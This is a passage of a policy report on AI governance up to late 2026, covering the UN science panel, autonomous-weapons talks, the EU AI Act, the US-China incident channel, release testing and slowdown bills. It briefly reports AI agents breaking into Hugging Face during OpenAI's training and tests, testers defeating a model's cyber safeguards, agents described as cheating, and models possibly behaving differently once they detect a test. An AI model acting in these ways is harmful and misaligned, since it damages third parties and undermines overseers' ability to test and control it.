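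The brief noted that liability cases would require courts to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses might be too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues think the brief gave too little weight to liability, a tool that already exists. The panel could probably have examined liability in more detail, but it could not have endorsed it without prescribing policy.

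Their objection to the language is stronger for some passages. The brief warns readers that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it also compares the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, and describes agents as willingly giving up a reward to benefit the group. Bengio's team would need better evidence than the agents' own text to show that this happened. A longer review by outside experts might have caught such passages.

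In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had criticised the preliminary report on similar grounds in July. The report defines AI systems as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who develop and train them, even though it identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the definition into their own policies. The panel can revise it in the next report, but a government that has written it into law may take much longer to change it.

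Others question the panel's independence. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but in June the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice, given that many members have links to technology companies and AI laboratories. In September Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Such ties give governments a reason to dismiss findings they dislike, even though they do not show that the findings are wrong. The panel still needs funding, and in June Bengio appealed to governments to keep funding its in-person meetings.

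Bengio's own advocacy may cause another difficulty. He told the Security Council that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel's rules bar it from prescribing policy, but they do not seem to bar its members from doing so. A government that opposes licensing might reasonably wonder whether a co-chair who wants it can assess the evidence impartially. But almost anyone who knows enough to lead such a panel will have an opinion about what governments should do.

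### The next report

At the end of September, the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed no other thematic brief, and there is no sign of one since. One brief in the first five months after the preliminary report is a slow start for a panel that promised to address developments as they arise. At that rate, the EU's suggestions alone would take several years to cover. But the members also have to write the panel's "first comprehensive report", due in 2027.

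That report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members will have had ten months since the preliminary report instead of four, which should leave more time for outside review.

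## 2014 to December 2026: negotiating international rules on AI

The UN's Global Dialogue cannot set binding rules, so governments that want them have to negotiate elsewhere. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. The European Union needed just over three years for its AI Act. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, needed about two and a half years for a convention on AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed within a week to warn each other about AI incidents.

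### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its parties first met to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. The UN uses the term for systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains.

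After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. A review conference in December 2021 could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. In November 2023 the parties asked the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument and to report to the next review conference in 2026. They did not say whether the instrument would be binding.

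The parties have spent twelve and a half years on preliminaries and have not yet opened formal talks. The figures for most arms control treaties leave out preliminaries, so by that measure the negotiation cycle has not started.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. At the review conference of 16–20 November 2026, Russia began by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Løvold (2026), describes what happened to the proposed mandate over the following days. The table gives the main versions of the mandate.

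| When | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

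The conference adopted the last version. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Løvold, who wants binding rules, thinks supporters of such rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

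The new mandate went only slightly further than the previous one. In 2023 the parties asked for elements of an instrument without deciding its legal status. Three years later they asked for the instrument itself, but still had not decided its status. If the experts finish on time, governments will have talked for more than fourteen years before deciding whether to write a treaty.

A majority vote would have produced a different result. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), although JURIST describes some of them as only open to the idea. Under a two-thirds rule like the Montreal Protocol's, 86 parties could have opened negotiations. But the United States, which prefers voluntary norms, and Russia, which maintains that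 existing law is enough, would not have had to join any resulting treaty.

Negotiations under the consensus rule have sometimes been faster. In October 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, about two years or less after preparatory work began and before armies had made any significant use of them. The United States had dropped its opposition only weeks earlier. As with the 1963 test ban, negotiations advanced once the governments blocking them changed their minds.

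States have also negotiated outside the CCW. When it failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 signed it fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. States could probably negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons as quickly this way, but the same three countries would stay out.

When the talks began in 2014, computers had only recently become good at recognising objects in photographs, and delegates were mostly discussing weapons that did not exist. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were using drones that could follow a target and finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. Armies had also begun using AI to propose targets for people to approve. The UN's description does not cover these targeting systems because a person still makes the decision, though they may have only seconds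 to check.

Delay could also make rules harder to enforce. The difference between a drone that waits for a human's approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an inspector couldn't see from outside, just as an inspector couldn't count the warheads on a missile in its silo. Governments could have verified a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) early on, but there may never have been a time when they could have verified limits on autonomous weapons. Even so, limits on a weapon are easier to agree before armies rely on it.

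### The EU AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which did not fit this structure because they have no single use.

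Member states noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, suggested leaving general-purpose systems out of the law, and in 2022 the French presidency suggested including them. The question was still a side issue when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council adopted a position that would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details for the Commission to settle.

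The European Parliament, which had more time to react, voted in June 2023 for specific obligations on the developers of foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly because they did not want to burden European start-ups. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council settled the matter in a three-day session that ended late on 8 December.

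The compromise sets two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

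The EU signed the Act on 13 June 2024, 38 months after the proposal. In that time, by METR's early estimates, the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly ten seconds to roughly ten minutes. The negotiators still managed to write a chapter on a kind of product that hardly anyone had used when they started, about a year after it became popular. They could do this because the law was unfinished and no single government had a veto. If they had finished in the summer of 2022, the EU would have had a law without rules for the models that now matter most, and amending it might have taken years.

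Making the new rules enforceable took longer. The obligations for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The compute threshold also soon began to go out of date, because OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, about six weeks after the Act entered into force.

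The drafters expected problems like this and gave the Commission several ways to update the Act.

| What can change | Procedure |
|---|---|
| The compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses | The Commission adopts a change, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time) |
| Which models count as posing systemic risk | The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, including after an alert from the Act's own scientific panel |
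| How developers can comply | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| Banned uses, main obligations and deadlines | New legislation |

The first procedure resembles tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization, since silence counts as consent in both. Once the Commission has decided what to do, the procedure is also faster than the ozone adjustments. Designation may be even more useful, because the Commission can respond to one worrying model without finding a number that suits all models.

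The best-known change to the Act so far delayed its rules for high-risk uses. The bodies writing the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, had fallen far behind, so the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council agreed to it in 2026. The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment software, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The high-risk requirements were in the original 2021 proposal, but they will take effect more than two years after the obligations for general-purpose models, which negotiators added later.

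### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, two years and five months after the negotiating committee first met in April 2022. An earlier committee had begun studying in 2019 whether a treaty was feasible, so the whole effort took about five years. The EU and eleven states outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations.

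ChatGPT came out eight months into the talks, but it caused the drafters much less trouble than it caused those working on the EU's AI Act. The convention sets no compute thresholds and lists no specific uses of AI. Under its 36 articles, governments are to make sure that AI systems respect principles such as privacy, equality and accountability, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. These principles apply as easily to a chatbot as to the AI systems that existed when the talks began, but each government has to work out what to require of a chatbot's developer.

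The negotiators reached agreement partly by limiting what the convention requires. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", an option that helped to keep the United States in the talks. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They also need not apply it to research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A government could ratify the convention without changing much about how it treats the leading AI companies.

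The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first ten to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had done so a year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius. The United States signed under Joe Biden, and ratification seems unlikely under Donald Trump. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

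### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Washington and Beijing reached the agreement in days, but they had been talking about AI for almost three years. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI risks. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

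The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 made the subject more urgent. On Sunday 20 September, during trade talks in the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent told CNBC about the agreement afterwards, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. He said he hoped the two sides would go on to agree on the main risks, including out-of-control agents and attacks by non-state groups.

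Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments' statements, released by 26 September, confirmed the dialogue and the channel. China's commerce ministry said the trade talks had already included a first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

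The statements devote only a few sentences to AI and use different names for it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese text, which refers to "AI incidents", and the American one, which refers to "SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

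Neither the US nor China has said who will staff the channel, which incidents should be reported or what the other side should do after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical accident could be mistaken for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Beijing might well suspect the US government, and an early warning through the channel could help only if Beijing believed it.

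The US government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone, and OpenAI did not disclose its part in the attack on Hugging Face until five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The September statements do not oblige companies to tell their governments sooner.

The memorandum establishing the hotline between Washington and Moscow, a frequent comparison, was more specific. The two governments signed it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. An annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and the teleprinters each side would supply. The line was working by the end of August. But having a line does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American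 counterpart.

### Whether the November exchange took place

The September statements promised another exchange in or by November. On 10 November Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a date for a separate session.

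Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Abiri called the channel a good first step but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

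There is no public sign that officials held a separate session by early December. They may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. Neither government has published any of the details that were missing in September.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said the leaders had reached a new understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. Only the first version would cover a small drone attack. Xinhua's account includes no military commitment.

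Bessent spoke on 20 November, while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons. A government can promise to keep humans involved and still refuse to be legally bound, but the contrast suggests that the Shenzhen understanding was easy to reach because nobody had to write it into law.

### Speed, legal force and detail

| Negotiation | Talks opened | Agreed | Time | Legal force | Detail |
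|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | Not yet | 12 years 6 months so far | Undecided | No agreed rules |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 3 years 2 months | Binding, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | 113 articles and 13 annexes |
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | 2 years 5 months | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | 36 articles, mostly principles |
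| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | September 2026 | About a week | Political commitment | A few sentences |

The bottom three rows fit the suspicion that governments agree quickly when they commit to little. The AI Act, the most demanding of the three agreements, took the longest, and the incident channel, the least demanding, was the quickest.

The autonomous weapons talks do not fit this pattern. They have taken four times as long as the AI Act, and governments have not yet accepted any binding rules. Even the eleven non-binding principles of 2019 came five years after the first meeting. The decision procedure and the number of governments with a veto seem to explain more of the difference in speed than how demanding the proposed rules were. EU governments could be outvoted and had shared institutions to write and enforce the law, whereas in Geneva Russia alone could get a verb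 removed from the text.

The US–China talks had other advantages. Only two governments had to agree, neither needed its legislature's consent, and a summit that week gave them a deadline. They could also cite a recent incident. With these advantages, they might have reached a somewhat more demanding agreement just as fast.

Ten weeks later, officials had still not published any of the definitions they had left out, which suggests that lack of time was not the only reason for omitting them. To decide which incidents to report, the two governments would have to decide how much each must reveal about its best models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could delay even that. The two governments were also still arguing over exports of AI chips to China, which Washington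 had restricted further in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

The channel was set up quickly largely because it put off the hard questions, though the small number of parties helped. That may still have been the right way to start. The Partial Test Ban also left out its hardest question, underground tests, and stayed useful for decades, and a working phone line is useful even before anyone has defined an incident. But the test ban was complete without underground tests, while an incident channel needs some idea of what counts as an incident. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best systems would have grown by about half in those ten weeks.

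### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

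Britain organised the Bletchley Park summit quickly, announcing it in June 2023 and holding it that November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks there, but it was not binding and set no rules for developers. By February 2025 the politics had changed, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit.

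The G20 is a sensible size for this kind of negotiation because it includes the United States, China and the EU but has far fewer members than the CCW. But like the CCW, it works by consensus, and the Trump administration had already rejected new global governance of AI at the Security Council in September. The easiest text to agree on in a year would affirm human control in general terms, much as Trump and Xi did in Shenzhen. Incident disclosure and independent checks would be harder to agree on, because governments would have to decide what companies must report and whom they must let in.

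Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could be waiting for the other members before regulating companies it already has the power to regulate.

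## 2023 to December 2026: proposals that do not depend on faster reports or treaties

Even if the G20 agrees a Manchester Compact in 2027, governments will still have to turn it into rules while AI companies release many new models. Some people therefore doubt that faster reports and treaties would be enough, and others think governments need something else more. They have proposed testing each model when it appears, slowing AI down, building resilience while adoption is slow, and agreeing in advance what governments will do when a model reaches a certain capability. A government could try all of these together, and the bills before the US Congress combine several of them.

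### Testing each model when it appears

AI capabilities jump when a company releases a better model, so an annual report may be out of date within days or still fairly accurate after months. Some people therefore think evaluators should test each model when it is released instead of on a fixed schedule.

Epoch AI doesn't need anyone's permission to test a model once it is on sale. Its staff can run the model through a set of benchmarks, as any customer could, and use the scores to place it on Epoch's index. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch published its own FrontierMath score for the model two days later. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon.

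Government institutes also test models before release, usually under voluntary agreements with the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and whether testers can get around its safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the British institute found ways "within hours" to defeat the model's safeguards against cyberattacks across the board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before the release, which an annual report could not have prompted it to do.

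GPT-5.6 was also the first model that the US government asked an American company to hold back before launch. Two weeks earlier, the government had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gives most of the dates in the table.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anthropic releases it to the public |
| 12 June | Fable 5 | The government bars non-US citizens from using it; Anthropic can't tell users apart and suspends access for everyone |
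| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI gives a preview to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Fable 5 | The government lifts its restrictions |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI releases it to the public |

The request to OpenAI came from the White House's cybersecurity and science offices. A source told Axios that they intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Mythos is a version of Fable 5 without its safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to trusted organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI did more tests, according to the newsletter *GPT-5.6 will see a wider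 release this week*.

Release testing is the only form of assessment so far that has kept up with AI. The public waited 13 days after the preview, and at METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best systems grows by less than a tenth in that period. According to Forkast's *The Federal Gate*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed in June lets the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days.

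But evaluators can test only what a company gives them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were running in OpenAI's own training and tests, so a review before public release would not have covered them. Companies also use their best models internally for some time before selling them, if they sell them at all.

The American review was secretive too. OpenAI told the government which companies were in the preview but did not name them publicly, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI also did not know in advance what standard it had to meet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later asked for a consistent process. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

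Other governments had even less say. The restrictions on Fable 5 applied to their citizens but not to Americans, and nobody had to show those governments the evidence. An IPCC summary takes years, but 195 governments have agreed to it by the time it comes out, while CAISI's approval of a model requires the agreement of only one department of one government.

Supporters reply that governments can share this work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of AI institutes in November 2024 and have run joint tests. China was not among them. If the institutes published enough detail, the UN panel could also use release tests in its thematic briefs, which would give the findings a wider audience.

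The case for release testing would be stronger if testing regularly found faults that companies then fixed, and if separate teams reached similar results on the same model. The case would be weaker if serious incidents kept coming from models that no outsider had tested, or if models that could recognise a test behaved well during testing and badly after release.

### Slowing AI down

If institutions can't become much faster, governments could try to slow AI progress. If the time horizon doubled once a year instead of every 3.6 months, it would grow by about 60% over eight months, the average age of the evidence in an annual report, compared with nearly fivefold now. Over 49 months, the average for a seven-year report, it would grow about 17-fold, compared with 12,500-fold now.

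People who want to slow AI development are usually more concerned about safety than about slow reports. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than today's, that competition stops any one company from waiting until somebody does, and that mistakes could be impossible to undo. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose the pause if companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading developer paused.

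Six months would not have been long enough for governments to do much. A pause starting on the day of the letter would have ended in September 2023, about six weeks before governments first met at Bletchley Park.

In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Because the ban would last until these conditions were met, and not for a fixed period, it couldn't expire before institutions were ready. But someone would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus, which is close to what the IPCC does. Companies waiting for permission would have strong reason to dispute that decision.

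On 16 September 2026 a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders after what it called a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". The coalition asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for a slowdown (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Two months later three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, went further and outlined the SAFE AI Act. Draft text followed on 2 December.

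The draft would let CAISI make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight". In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think it could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. If METR is right that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, limiting automation would address the cause more directly than limiting computing power.

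Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best systems would be 32 times longer by then. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Jacobs describes this power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

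The usual objection to a slowdown is that a country that slows AI development will lose its lead to one that doesn't. American companies compete with capable Chinese models that anyone can download, and in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI narrowed the gap with the best American systems. Supporters of a slowdown reply that American companies are still ahead, so a US law would slow the most advanced models, and that the United States and China could later check on each other. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the two countries stop training new frontier models in 2029 while they install the technology to verify a deal, and resume in 2030 under negotiated rules. The Center for AI Safety's summary lists chip tracking and data centre monitoring among the verification methods.

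This reply brings back the problem of slow diplomacy. A country can slow its own companies by law, but slowing their foreign rivals as well requires a treaty, and its verification rules would probably be among the hardest ever negotiated. The two governments have not yet published a definition of an AI incident.

Compliance with a cap on the growth of capabilities would also be hard to measure. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR's reasonable estimates of the change in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A company accused of exceeding the cap could easily find an analysis showing that it had complied. A cap on inputs would be easier to enforce but would not cover improvements in methods.

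Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to making it the main way to keep society safe because that leaves the institutions as they are. The nuclear test-ban talks partly support this, since pausing tests for almost three years did not settle the dispute over inspections.

The public might accept a slowdown. In a 2026 Pew survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was "advancing too quickly", and a poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to support slowing it. A limited slowdown, such as a legal cap on the computing power that American companies can use, would strengthen the case for slowing AI if it gave safety researchers time to solve a problem they had previously failed to solve. It would weaken the case if foreign developers caught up, or if governments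 were no better prepared when it ended.

### Relying on slow adoption and building resilience

Kapoor and two colleagues think many AI executives and some of their harshest critics wrongly expect more capable AI to transform society more or less by itself. The researchers also consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but trials on patients take years. They ask whether regulators could make the trials faster without making them less safe.

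Narayanan and Kapoor set out much of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Electric motors did little for factories for decades, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and work processes around them. If AI spreads as slowly, a ministry concerned with jobs or schools has years to respond to a new capability. An annual report would be good enough for that ministry, and even one every five years might be useful.

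Kapoor and colleagues also argue for resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Measures like this avoid much of the evidence dilemma because they are worth having even if the forecasts are wrong.

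Some evidence supports the gap they describe between capability and useful work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on the kind of remote freelance projects that companies pay people to do, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects to a professional standard. Kapoor and colleagues also asked experts to review research papers written by AI agents, and the reviewers "unambiguously rejected" them. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index was only 2.5% eight months earlier, so at least one of the bottlenecks may be easing quickly.

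Slow adoption offers much less protection against cyberattacks, because one person with one capable model can attack hospitals or banks that haven't adopted AI. The Hugging Face incident happened without anyone intending harm and without any customer using the agents. Biological weapons pose the same problem, since a single group with expert help could be enough to carry out an attack. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about AI: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

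Slow adoption may make this kind of threat worse, because defenders are often the ones who adopt slowly. A large bank can buy the latest model and put a team to work on the flaws it finds, but a small water utility may take years to replace its equipment. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using a version of Mythos in April 2026, while CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure, reportedly had no access.

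Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core of American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they conclude that resilience is needed, but they think rapid adoption leaves less time to build it, at least in this sector.

Defenders of the slow-adoption argument can reply that cyberattacks are a reason for resilience, and that system owners can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI similarly says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended target. That is encouraging for organisations with good defences. Those without them will need money and help. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for work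 on resilience, though spending it well may take time.

The best test is whether harm rises with capability or with adoption. If models keep improving at hacking but the damage from attacks stays roughly level, then resilience and the practical difficulties of crime are limiting it, and Kapoor and colleagues are right about what matters. If the damage grows as fast as the models improve, governments can't rely on slow adoption for protection. The time that ordinary organisations take to fix a known flaw is also worth tracking, since attackers can use the flaw until then.

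### Agreeing in advance what a capability will trigger

In most of the treaties in the earlier sections, governments first noticed a problem and then negotiated a response. They could instead agree on the response beforehand and tie it to a measurement of what AI models can do. Once a model could, say, guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to secure it against theft or keep it off the market, without new talks. Supporters argue that agreement is easier to reach early, while nobody knows whose model will be affected, and that people who doubt the danger can also agree, since the rule would require nothing unless the capability appeared.

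AI companies already have rules like this in their safety frameworks. These rules let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 without waiting for a report or a law. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, measured their own models against them, and can change the rules. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

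Governments have made less progress. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks. No treaty contains such a threshold yet. The American bills would put the decision into national law, but they differ a good deal on who would measure the risks.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could act |
|---|---|---|
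| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | When a model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before every release of an advanced model, which would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | When a model is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay | When a model poses an imminent risk above a fixed level of harm |

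Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked to Politico in October 2026, has the most precise trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the details. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

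A precise threshold would tell a company what it had to avoid and prevent officials from holding up a model because they disliked its maker. But it would also limit what the government could do below that threshold. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, it was reacting to a way around the model's safeguards that Anthropic called "narrow" and no more useful to criminals than other public models. Officials would have struggled to show an imminent risk of 50 casualties. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after protests from safety advocates.

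If the June restrictions were an overreaction, a high threshold would have prevented that mistake. But companies have an interest in setting the threshold high, which is why the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted the government to set the standards.

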